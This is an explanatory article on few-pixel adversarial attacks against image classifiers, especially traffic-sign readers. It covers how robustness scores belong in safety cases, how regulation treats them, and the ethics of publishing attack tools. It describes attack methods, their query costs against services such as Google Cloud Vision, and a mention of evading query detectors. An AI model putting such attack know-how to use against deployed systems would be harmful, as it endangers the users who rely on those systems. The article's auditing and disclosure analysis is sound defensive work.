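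Researchers carried out every attack described here, on public models, a commercial service or a closed test site. Others may have used such attacks unnoticed, because a successful attack looks like an ordinary mistake by the model, and the company may never save the image or examine it closely enough to find the altered pixels. A lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be for burglary, which the victim usually notices.

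Few-pixel attacks keep getting easier against services that accept uploaded files and return scores. An attacker who can download working code and pay a few dollars for queries doesn't need to understand gradients. But low query costs do little for an attacker who has to get the pixels through a camera.

Some researchers argue that the weaknesses matter even without an attacker. Sara Rampazzi, who led the stereo work, told the University of Florida that "it's not a matter of imagining a sophisticated attacker", because fences and other regular objects can cause the same error. *SegPAR* makes a similar argument about sparse attacks, comparing them to dead or stuck pixels in a sensor.

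The argument is much stronger for stripes than for scattered pixels, because striped objects are common and their pattern causes the error directly. Dead pixels appear at random, without the repeated queries an attack uses to find pixels that change the label. Even the easiest image in the Google Cloud Vision test took 99 queries.

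## How should attack results count in a safety assessment?

A hypothetical car has a classifier that reads traffic signs. The classifier labels 98% of 1,000 test photographs correctly, but its robust accuracy is only 5% when an attack can change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in each photograph. This means that for about 95% of the photographs, either the classifier already gives the wrong label or some change to 20 pixels makes it do so. Someone who has to approve the car could misread the result as meaning that the classifier fails 95% of the time.

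The example is invented, but attacks on traffic-sign classifiers do work. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists success rates of 26% to 50% across German traffic signs and handwritten digits for one method that changes a single pixel.

### Three questions about one classifier

The person approving the car needs to know how often the classifier misreads signs in ordinary driving, how easily someone could deliberately make it misread one, and how often a misreading hurts anyone. The 5% figure is evidence only about misreadings caused by an attacker who can set individual pixels.

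For ordinary driving, the best evidence is the 2% error rate on unaltered photographs, provided they resemble what the car's camera will record. A car that passes 50 signs a day would then misread about one a day. Most mistakes are harmless. Reading a limit of 50 as 30, for example, only slows the car down. Suppose one misreading in ten would make the car speed up, and the driver or the car's map corrects 99% of those. A dangerous misreading then goes uncorrected about once every 1,000 days. Raising robust accuracy from 5% to 50% wouldn't change these numbers.

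Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a comparison of training methods, distinguish adversarial robustness from probabilistic robustness. A model is adversarially robust on an image if no change within the limit can make its label wrong. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the label stays correct after a random change. For an image x with true label y,

PR(x) = P(the label of x + δ is y),

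where δ is a change drawn at random from a distribution that the tester chooses.

Suppose that, for every photograph, one in a million random 20-pixel changes makes a classifier give the wrong label. The classifier's probabilistic robustness is then 99.9999%, but its true robust accuracy is 0%, because at least one such change exists for every photograph.

Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly calls training against the worst case overly conservative and proposes training for robustness to most changes instead of all. But the measured probability that a system is robust depends on which changes the tester samples. If real cameras never produce those changes, a result of 99.9999% is little evidence of how the system will perform on the road.

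### What random faults do

Dead pixels are a realistic fault that can be compared directly with the attack. Suppose the camera takes frames of 1,920 × 1,200 pixels and the sign fills a block of 32 × 32 pixels. If 20 pixels die at random positions, the chance that at least one lands on the sign is under 1%, and the chance that all 20 do is about 10⁻⁶⁷. About 45,000 pixels, or 2% of the sensor, would have to die before the sign contained 20 dead pixels on average.

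Those 20 pixels would also have to be in the right places. In the simplified model from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a random set of 20 pixels succeeds at most about once in 70 million tries. Dead pixels are black, whereas an attacker can choose the most damaging colour.

A pixel changed by an attack and a dead pixel in a camera can also differ in size. The German traffic sign images that Zhong and Liu used range from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels, and they resized them all to 224 × 224. In the smallest images, one camera pixel becomes a patch of roughly 220 pixels. An attack on the enlarged image can therefore alter finer detail than the camera recorded, while a dead pixel in the camera would spoil a whole patch.

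Su and colleagues compared random one-pixel changes with their one-pixel attack, which uses evolutionary search, on 500 images from a noisier version of CIFAR-10. For the random changes, they made repeated attempts, each changing one random pixel to a random colour, and recorded whether any attempt produced a wrong label.

| Network | Images broken by the search | Images broken by random changes |
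|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% |

In the random tests, an image counts as broken if any of many attempts works, so the high results aren't fault rates either. The paper gives two different numbers of attempts, 100 per image and 80,000 evaluations. Taken at face value, the results imply that one random change breaks an image on the all-convolutional network with an average probability of at least 0.5% if there were 100 attempts, or at least 0.0006% if there were 80,000. The test also included images that the networks already got wrong.

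The table shows that an attack result is a poor guide to random faults, so an auditor who wants to know about those has to test them separately. The all-convolutional network and VGG16 differ by only five points under the search, but random changes caused the first to misclassify three times as many images as the second.

Object detectors show a much larger gap between random and deliberate changes. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, blackened up to 500 random pixels in street images, about 0.1% of each image. They measured average precision, which combines how many cars a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. In the worst case among six detectors, average precision fell from 88% to 84%. The RFPAR attack also changed about 0.1% of the pixels in driving images, but made the YOLOv8 detector miss more than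 90% of the objects it had found before. The two tests used different detectors, images and measures, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The same pattern appears when every pixel can change. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) describes a network that tells cats from aeroplanes. The network still labelled two example images correctly after large random changes, but an attack flipped both labels while changing each colour value by at most 0.19 for the cat and 0.05 for the aeroplane, on a scale from 0 to 1.

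### The rule of three

An auditor can measure the effect of random faults directly. Suppose the auditor takes 3,000 photographs of signs that the classifier reads correctly, blackens 20 random pixels in each and finds that every label stays correct. This result limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, though it doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

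(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure.

The auditor can multiply this bound by the frequency of the fault. If one car in 1,000 has 20 dead pixels in the part of the image where signs appear, the fault causes at most about one misreading per million signs across the fleet. This average may hide a bad case, because dead pixels stay in the same place. One car might misread the same sign every morning while every other car reads it correctly.

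The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 photographs are video frames of only 100 signs, and frames of the same sign nearly always succeed or fail together, the bound is closer to 3/100, or 3%. The same problem arises in simulated driving. Ceccarelli and Secci ran a self-driving program with a working camera on 50 straight routes and 50 routes with one turn, and it had no collisions. The rule of three would put the collision rate below 3% per run, but that bound applies at best to the one small simulated town used for every run, where the other cars and pedestrians always started in the same positions.

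An adversary doesn't choose pixels at random, so the rarity of pixel sets that work doesn't limit what an adversary can do. In a simplified model where one set in 70 million works, 3,000 random trials have about a 0.004% chance of finding one, while a search that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

Running more random trials doesn't solve the problem. There are about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,024. Even if the auditor showed that fewer than one set in a billion is harmful, that could still leave 10³² harmful sets for an attacker to find.

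The rule can put an upper limit on a particular attack's success rate. If that attack fails on all 3,000 randomly chosen photographs, it would probably succeed on fewer than 0.1% of similar ones. A different attack might still succeed on most of them.

### Weather, blur and dirty lenses

One objection to attack testing is that it distracts from common faults, and Ceccarelli and Secci's results support this. They simulated many kinds of camera fault, with several versions of each. The table gives average precision for one of their detectors, based on ResNet50.

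| Fault | Average over versions | Worst version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | |
| Dirt on the lens | 86% | 78% |
| Scratched or broken lens | 82% | 60% |
| Raindrops on the lens | 67% | 21% |

Every version of rain, dirt or damage covers more of the image than a few pixels, so the worst ones unsurprisingly do more harm than 500 dead pixels. With a moderately strong blur, none of the six detectors scored above 60%, although a person could still see the vehicles.

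These results don't show which fault causes the most accidents, because that also depends on how often each one occurs. Ceccarelli and Secci wanted to rate each fault's risk but couldn't find reliable data to do so. Still, almost every car drives in the rain, and cameras can detect and correct dead pixels automatically. A developer with one week for testing would probably learn more from testing the effects of rain than from running a sparse attack.

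The objection would be weaker if resistance to sparse attacks also made a model more reliable in bad weather. The evidence on this is indirect and mostly discouraging. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images in which a small, random share of colour values were set to 0 or 1. They tested one of these networks on 19 kinds of damage to CIFAR-100 images, four of which were noise. The noise column below is calculated from the two averages they report.

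| Training images | Error, undamaged images | Error, noise | Error, other damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.2% | 70.6% | 46.2% |
| Up to 1% of values changed | 24.1% | 53.2% | 45.8% |
| Up to 3% of values changed | 23.6% | 56.4% | 44.8% |
| Mixture of three kinds of random change | 26.0% | 30.2% | 41.8% |

Training on scattered changes helped a lot against noise, which resembles them, but hardly at all against the other kinds of damage. The mixture, which added two kinds of whole-image change, did better against both noise and the other damage but raised the error on undamaged images by almost three points. All of these changes were random, so the study doesn't directly show what training against sparse attacks would do.

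Training against attacks that change every pixel slightly gives more hopeful results. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports that adversarial training with very small changes helps models handle ordinary image damage. Its method beat eight others on 15 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 images, finishing 3.7 points ahead of the runner-up. According to *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), many researchers had believed that adversarial training doesn't help models handle such damage, or even makes them worse at it.

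Zhang and colleagues compared 229 models and found that adversarial training usually improved robustness to random changes too, while training on random changes gave much less protection against attacks. But their random changes were small amounts of noise, which are very different from fog. Vo and colleagues' tests are also evidence against a simple link between the two kinds of robustness, since the network they trained on stylised images handled ordinary damage better but gained little or no resistance to sparse attacks.

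None of these studies measured how a model trained against sparse attacks performs in fog or blur. Until someone does, a score against 20-pixel attacks, good or bad, shouldn't count as evidence of whether the car can read signs in the rain.

### What attack tests can still contribute

An attack test can refute a claim. If the developer says that no 20 faulty pixels could change the label, a single saved photograph in which 20 changed pixels produce the wrong label disproves it. The developer could still claim, for example, that random faults cause fewer than one misreading in 1,000, and support that weaker claim with random trials.

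Attacks can also show which mistakes are easy to cause. Su and colleagues found that changing one pixel could often make a classifier label a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as a car. For the sign classifier, a similar table would show whether a limit of 30 tends to be misread as 20 or as 80, which matters far more for safety than the total number of errors. The test only shows which mistakes are easy to cause on purpose, so the developer would still need to check whether the same ones happen on real roads.

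Individual photographs that are misclassified after one or two pixel changes are also worth examining. They may show faded or partly hidden signs that need more training examples. Su and colleagues' results suggest that poor images may be easier to attack, since the search succeeded on the noisier CIFAR-10 images two to three times as often as on the ordinary ones. However, they also changed the networks and the rules for choosing images between the two tests, so the noise may explain only part of the difference.

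Attack results can also be used to compare releases. Suppose robust accuracy falls from 5% to 1% on the same photographs while ordinary accuracy stays at 98%. If the fall is larger than the margin of error, the model has changed in a way the ordinary test missed, and the developer should find out how. Blocking the release for this reason alone would be premature, because the new version may be just as reliable on the road.

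These uses justify running attacks as a diagnostic test, much as an engineer might bend a part until it breaks to find where it is weak, but they don't justify using the 5% figure to calculate how often the car will crash.

### Where the result belongs in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes one framework for making this argument, AMLAS, which gives developers a process and templates for machine-learning components. Each template breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support them.

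For the car, the broad claim might be that a misread sign won't make it drive dangerously fast. The developer could support it with three narrower claims:

- The classifier misreads at most 2% of signs in the conditions for which the car is approved.
- Outsiders cannot alter the images between the camera and the classifier.
- The car doesn't speed up because of a sign alone if its map gives a lower limit.

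The attack result is consistent with all of these claims, but it makes the last two much more important. With robust accuracy at 5%, the developer has to assume that anyone who controls the image data can make the classifier misread almost any sign. The car's safety then depends on keeping attackers out and on limiting the harm a wrong label can cause.

Some safety cases leave attacks out. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) works through an example in which the chance of a deliberate attack was negligible, according to the risk analysis. The developers therefore needed evidence only about natural variation, such as dust on the lens. They also needed a written justification approved by experts in safety, AI and the field of use.

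Leaving attacks out of a safety case is reasonable for a sealed camera in a place that attackers have no reason to target. That judgement depends on how likely an attack is, and a faster search algorithm hardly changes the likelihood if the attacker still can't reach the image data. The judgement would need to be reviewed if a later update let the car send or receive camera images over the internet. A safety case that leaves attacks out should therefore list the assumptions it relies on, so that attacks can be reconsidered if any of them stops being true.

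The car also needs protection for when the classifier is wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) argues that a system shouldn't blindly trust the output of machine learning models, and surveys monitors that check that output while the system runs. A simple monitor could reject a speed limit of 120 on a residential street.

Backups help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the classifier misreads 2% of frames and the car takes a majority vote over five frames of each sign. If the errors were independent, the vote would be wrong about once in 13,000 signs. But a dirty lens or a sticker on the sign affects all five frames, so the vote may be wrong almost as often as a single frame. A second camera running the same model has a similar weakness. A map can be out of date, but changing a few pixels in a camera image doesn't affect it.

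An extra sensor can add a new way to fail. Two of the detectors in Ceccarelli and Secci's study used a pair of cameras to judge distance. They coped better with lens flare than the single-camera detectors, but a severe brightness fault in one camera ruined their results because they needed both images. Running several sensors or models in parallel also takes extra computation and work to keep them synchronised, as *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) notes.

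A safety case should also consider attacks and bad conditions together. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested an altered stop sign in severe sun glare. The perception system failed to detect the sign reliably within the distance needed for safe driving, and small changes in the sun's height made a large difference. A developer who tested the altered sign only in good light could miss this failure.

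Whether an error leads to harm also depends on the road and the traffic. In Ceccarelli and Secci's simulator, some cars completed a straight route even when the camera image was entirely black, because nothing was in the way. Most collisions happened on turns. The analysis therefore has to cover the whole car and its surroundings.

### What the rules ask for

As of December 2026, the main rules and standards on AI robustness leave most of these decisions to the developer.

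Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets separate requirements for faults and attacks. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and developers may use backups for this. Systems must also have measures against attacks where appropriate, and the article lists adversarial examples among those attacks. It doesn't specify which test to run, how many pixels an attack may change or what score is good enough.

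Article 15 doesn't apply yet because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) says the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

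The listed uses include safety components in the management of road traffic, so Article 15 could cover a sign classifier in a roadside control system. It doesn't directly cover a sign classifier in a car, because the Act leaves cars to EU vehicle-approval law. Under the Act, the Commission is to take the same requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the details. If a developer follows one, regulators assume the system meets the corresponding legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286, which covers quality management. The European Parliament describes the rest as still under development, so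 there is no harmonised standard for robustness testing yet.

Article 15 does not specify which attacks to use or what counts as a pass, so the committees that write these standards could choose both. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the committees work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. The US standards agency NIST published the current edition in March 2025 and describes it as voluntary guidance. Sparse attacks fall under evasion, which means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The document helps an auditor state what kind of attacker a test assumed, but it doesn't set a passing score.

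**ISO/PAS 8800**, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), covers the risk that an AI component's errors make the vehicle behave unsafely. The specification describes properties that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It does not cover the details of specific AI methods such as deep neural networks. A late draft has a section on designing metrics and thresholds, which suggests that developers have to derive their own.

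*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to an object detector and includes a section on verifying the AI component. The specification may soon change, because ISO has listed it as due for revision since February 2026.

**ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design isn't good enough, for example when a camera system can't cope with low sun. Developers must set acceptance criteria and show that the remaining risk meets them. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and random hardware faults, which ISO 26262 covers instead. It therefore suits evidence about rain and glare but not the 5% figure.

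**UN Regulation 155** covers vehicle cybersecurity and is binding in the EU and other places that apply it. Manufacturers must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect against them and test whether the protections work. An annex lists threats to consider, including interference with sensors, but it doesn't mention adversarial examples.

| Rule | Status | Names a test? | Names a type of image change? | Sets a threshold? |
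|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Adversarial examples in general | No |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Voluntary guidance | No required test | Describes evasion attacks | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, due for revision | None in its scope | None in its scope | Developer appears to set it |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | No single required test | Poor conditions, not attacks | Developer sets it |
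| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where adopted | Security testing in general | Sensor interference in general | No |

The lack of a fixed test has some advantages. If a regulator required 50% robust accuracy under sparse-PGD, a developer could pass with a model like sAT, which was trained against that attack and does much worse against others. A better rule would require testing against several kinds of attack and let the list change as stronger ones appear. It would also have to specify what the attacker can do, since an attacker could plausibly change 20 scattered pixels in an uploaded file but not on a roadside sign.

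### What cheaper tests change

What counts as "appropriate" or "unreasonable" depends partly on what a careful developer could have done. The AI Act makes this explicit by requiring developers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. A small company could reasonably say that testing every release was too much work when a thorough attack took days, but that is much harder to argue now that GRS can test 1,000 small images in under three minutes.

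A well-known formula in American negligence law compares the cost of a precaution with the size of the harm multiplied by how much the precaution lowers its probability. By this formula, if an attack test costs $1,000 including the engineer's time, and a crash would cost $10 million, the test is worth running if it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the crash. If the test cost $100,000, the chance would have to be more than 1 in 100. Cheaper attacks therefore make testing reasonable even when the threat is fairly remote.

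Fixing the weakness may still make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, sTRADES training lowered ordinary accuracy by about four points. The same drop would triple the sign classifier's ordinary error rate from 2% to 6%, and the car would misread three signs a day instead of one. Those extra errors would outweigh the benefit of protection against an attacker who may never appear. The loss can be smaller, though. Zhong and Liu's traffic-sign classifier lost only about a tenth of a point. A developer should measure the loss before deciding, and can reasonably choose to protect the camera data instead.

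Attacks that need little compute also leave less excuse for skipping ordinary tests, which need even less. GRS can use up to 30,000 forward-pass units on one photograph when the attack fails. Testing 3,000 photographs with random dead pixels takes 3,000 units, as would testing them with blur or simulated rain.

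## Should faster attack tools be published?

Researchers who build sparse attacks usually publish them in full. Vo and colleagues put the code for BruSLeAttack online, along with altered images for readers to try, and present the attack as a way to evaluate models' weaknesses faster. The code is also public for Sparse-RS, sigma-zero, sparse-PGD and *RLGPA*, a label-only attack from November 2026. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes a promise to release the code for GRS and the result for every test image.

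Hack The Box, a company that trains security professionals, offers a course on sparse attacks as part of a training path it runs in collaboration with Google. The course, PandaSt0rm's *AI Evasion*, teaches JSMA and ElasticNet, a 2018 attack that penalises the total size of the changes so that most of them shrink to zero. Both attacks are well behind current research, so a graduate who tested a model with only these two would probably overstate its robustness.

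Vo and colleagues don't mention telling Google about their test of Google Cloud Vision, either in the paper's account of the test or on the project page, *Demonstration of BruSLeAttack*, though they may have done so privately. The project page adds an example in which the service labelled a traffic sign "tree" after fewer than 500 queries. Google's research credits helped pay for the work, but nobody at the company necessarily knew about the test.

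The abstract of the stereo-camera study by Bhupathiraju and colleagues doesn't mention contact with the makers of the two commercial cameras either, though abstracts usually omit such details. GRS's developers attacked only research models, so they had no vendor to warn.

*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of attacks on Anthropic, Google and OpenAI language models, is more explicit about its disclosure decisions, so readers can judge them. Its author withheld the exact prompts that worked but offered the full materials to researchers on request. The author told no vendor before publication, reasoning that the general techniques were already widely known.

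### How coordinated disclosure works

In software security, researchers usually tell the vendor first and publish later. A typical case goes like this:

1. A researcher finds a flaw, such as a login page that accepts an empty password, and works out which versions have it.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the company, with instructions for reproducing it.
3. The company confirms the flaw and agrees a publication date with the researcher, often about 90 days away.
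4. The company writes a patch, tests it and sends it to users.
5. The researcher publishes the details. If the company has ignored the report, the researcher may publish anyway once the deadline passes.

The delay keeps the details from attackers until users have the patch, and the deadline gives the company a reason to hurry. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why this tends to work. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the same flaw themselves, so secrecy wouldn't protect users for long.

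A sparse attack is harder to fit into these steps. BruSLeAttack broke convolutional networks and a transformer, so the weakness isn't limited to one company's models, and nobody has a list of everyone who uses such models. There is also no complete patch to send them, so most users would be no safer after 90 days. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in the GRS tests, sTRADES, still misclassified 42% of images when the attack could change 20 pixels.

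A hosted service is a partial exception, because its owner can change it for every customer at once. Google could return fewer scores, add noise or look for long runs of similar queries. Random noise alone made BruSLeAttack much less effective in tests. Advance notice would give a company time to try these measures and check how they affect ordinary customers.

It therefore makes sense to treat a new attack method differently from a result about a named product. Researchers who find that Google's service mislabels ten images can email the company and perhaps delay publication briefly. Waiting to publish the algorithm until every image classifier can resist it would delay publication indefinitely.

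The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet but withheld the methods, since users can move to newer standards that the weaknesses don't affect. Users of image classifiers have no such standard to move to, so delaying the release of faster attack tools would achieve much less.

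### When does publication help attackers more?

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their analysis after OpenAI decided in 2019 to delay releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and its critics borrowed arguments from the same field. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides were relying on an analogy with software security that might not hold for AI.

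They compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, leaving out knowledge that either group would have had anyway. They say the attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the research but not to do it themselves. For BruSLeAttack, that might be someone who can run a Python program and pay for queries but couldn't design the search. Publishing working code brings less skilled people into the zone.

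Publishing a faster attack helps defenders only if they can act on the information, so the cost of a fix matters a great deal. As a hypothetical example, suppose a publication leads to 200 extra attacks that cost their victims $500 each, or $100,000 in total. If it also prompts 50 companies to fix weaknesses that would have cost them $5,000 each, it prevents $250,000 in losses and does more good than harm. If the fix is so expensive that only ten companies make it, the publication prevents $50,000 in losses and does more harm than good.

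Shevlane and Dafoe's example of a weakness without an easy fix is a 2003 paper in which a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. The researcher knew of no simple and completely effective remedy except to give up master keys, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Sparse attacks also lack an easy, complete fix, but the wrong labels they produce do harm only if someone relies on them, whereas a master key lets a thief in immediately.

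Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. That reason has little to do with image classifiers, but their point about missing fixes does apply. The case for restraint is therefore weaker for attacks on image classifiers than for voice cloning, but stronger than for an ordinary software bug. They leave out the general benefits of open science, which a researcher would have to weigh separately.

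### How much did BruSLeAttack add?

Sparse-RS was already public when BruSLeAttack appeared. On the five Google Cloud Vision images where both attacks succeeded, BruSLeAttack used an average of about 920 fewer queries per image, which would save 92 cents at a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand queries. It also succeeded on five images where Sparse-RS ran out of queries, but an attacker free to choose the image already had a tool that worked.

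Shevlane and Dafoe would object to part of this argument. They think researchers shouldn't excuse a publication by pointing out that it adds only a little to earlier papers, or that someone else would soon publish the same thing. They suggest asking what decision you would want the whole field to make.

The field's overall progress is much larger than one paper's contribution. Sparse-RS came out in 2020, a year after CornerSearch, and did far better with a sixtieth of the queries. An attack that was impractical against a paid service became cheap, largely through open publication.

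But the same progress gave auditors a usable test. If the whole field had kept its attacks private after 2019, outside testers would still be using CornerSearch or nothing, and companies would have had less reason to think their models were weak. Both the possible harm and the benefit of publishing look larger when the field is judged as a whole.

### The case for open release

Defenders can't test their systems against an attack they don't have. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) describes attack tools for security teams, including evasion attacks on image models for testers who have full access to the models and for those who can only query them. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records an exercise in which Microsoft's testers used an automated system to keep altering an image until a new product misclassified it.

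Publishing faster attack tools helps smaller defenders most. A small company that sells a sign classifier may have no one who could write GRS, and the auditor it hires may not either. Microsoft could probably build such tools without help, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies are often the defenders most able to make a discovery themselves.

Public attacks also expose defences that only seem to work. If sparse-PGD were public but GRS were not, a company might deploy sTRADES without knowing that it is much less robust than tests with sparse-PGD suggest.

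A written description isn't always a good substitute for the code. One equation in the BruSLeAttack paper conflicts with its pseudocode, so someone who followed the equation would build a different attack. GRS's developers also ran a version of their search that proposes changes in the same way as Sparse-RS. In five CIFAR-10 settings, the share of images it failed to break was 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points higher than with the official Sparse-RS code. The difference is small, but some published attacks beat their rivals by no more than that.

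The main reason for wanting a faster attack is to test new models, which a developer couldn't do if researchers published only the altered images and not the tool. The images would be enough to show that sTRADES is weaker than it looked, since anyone with the model could check that it gets them wrong.

### The case for restraint

When a new attack needs fewer queries than earlier ones, limiting queries protects a service less. A provider might allow 1,000 similar queries from one customer because the best known attack needs several thousand, and then a new paper cuts that to a few hundred. The provider can at least respond by lowering the limit, which it would have had no reason to do if attackers had made the same improvement in private.

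Fixes also reach some products slowly. A factory camera may run the same model for ten years, and its maker may have no way to update it. A 90-day delay would barely help that camera, and a delay long enough to help would also keep the tool from defenders for a decade. Fortunately, an attack on scattered pixels is hard to carry out through a lens. The stripes that fool stereo cameras are more worrying, but an attacker can copy them from a description or a photograph, so withholding code wouldn't help much. Bhupathiraju and colleagues published the attack together with a way to detect and suppress the false distances it causes, which gives camera makers a starting point for a defense.

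Ready-made code also helps people who couldn't have written it. PandaSt0rm's course requires solid Python and some knowledge of gradients and optimisation, but running a finished program requires much less knowledge. There is little sign that real attackers use such programs against vision systems, though a successful attack could easily go unnoticed.

Withholding code probably stops fewer people from using an attack than it did in 2020, because AI agents can now implement some attacks from a paper. A researcher who wants to keep an attack from unskilled users may therefore also have to withhold part of the method, which makes the paper much less useful to everyone else.

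Holding back only papers on attacks would also leave attackers free to learn from papers on defences. Shevlane and Dafoe note that an attacker can use the design of a detection system to evade it. Researchers have already beaten three published detectors of repeated queries with an attack designed to evade them. Few people would conclude that companies should keep all their defences secret, because outsiders could not then find out which ones work.

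### Which tools work on other people's systems?

The arguments for and against release depend on the access an attack needs.

| Attack | What the user needs | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GRS | The model and its gradients | Promised |
| Sparse-PGD | The model and its gradients | Public |
| Sparse-RS | Confidence scores | Public |
| BruSLeAttack | Confidence scores | Public |
| RLGPA | The final label | Public |

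GRS is most useful to people who own a model or have permission to test it. It can't attack a hosted service directly, because it needs gradients that the service doesn't provide. There is a strong case for releasing it immediately. Until the code is out, other researchers can't easily check its results.

White-box tools can still do harm. Anyone can compute gradients for a model whose weights are public, and many commercial products are built on such models. An attacker can also prepare an image on one network and use it against another, and this often worked in tests of sparse-PGD.

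BruSLeAttack and RLGPA need only what a customer can see, so they are equally useful to an outside auditor and an attacker. A company could respond to BruSLeAttack by hiding its model's scores, which is one of the simplest defences, but RLGPA makes that less effective because it works without them. Like SparseEvo, RLGPA works backwards from an image that already has the label the attacker wants. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 that could change 1% of the image, RLGPA succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 25% for SparseEvo.

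RLGPA also learns from experience which kind of step to try next. After it had been trained on 40 images, the median number of colour values it had to change on a fixed set of test images fell from 165 to 23. Publishing the trained program would save new users that training, but 40 images is so few that withholding it would hardly slow anyone down.

Researchers can release an attack tool in part. Shevlane and Dafoe list levels of release, from basic results through detailed results and code to easy-to-use tools, and suggest that researchers can share some material only with other scientists. For an attack like BruSLeAttack, a reasonable compromise would be to publish the algorithm and the code for research models but leave out any script that connects it to a particular company's service. Auditors would lose little because they can write that script themselves, but so can competent attackers,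 so leaving it out would mainly keep out casual users.

### What conferences ask for

BruSLeAttack appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference that in 2024 encouraged authors to add an ethics statement but didn't require one. Security conferences tend to expect more. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, for example, has told authors that they should normally disclose vulnerabilities to affected vendors, and that doing so 45 to 90 days before publication is reasonable.

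The same experiment can therefore face different expectations depending on where researchers submit it. A machine-learning conference could remove most of this difference by asking researchers who report an attack on a live service whether they told the operator and, if not, why. This wouldn't force anyone to delay publishing an algorithm, and readers wouldn't have to guess whether the operator was told when a paper doesn't mention it.

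### Will a vendor accept the report?

A researcher who wants to report an attack to a vendor may have no clear way to do it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The rest offered little more than a contact address.

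Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI risks in their policies. Four policies listed adversarial examples as in scope and one ruled them out, so the 80% acceptance rate that Piao and colleagues report is based on only five policies. Under nearly all the policies, a researcher with an adversarial image has to guess whether the company wants it reported.

Google and Microsoft have been clearer than most about when an altered input counts as a security problem. Google (2023) announced that an altered input is in scope if an attacker can "reliably trigger a misclassification in a security control" and abuse the result, and later included these criteria in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. Microsoft (2023) requires that the alteration consistently lead to wrong outputs and have a "demonstrable security impact".

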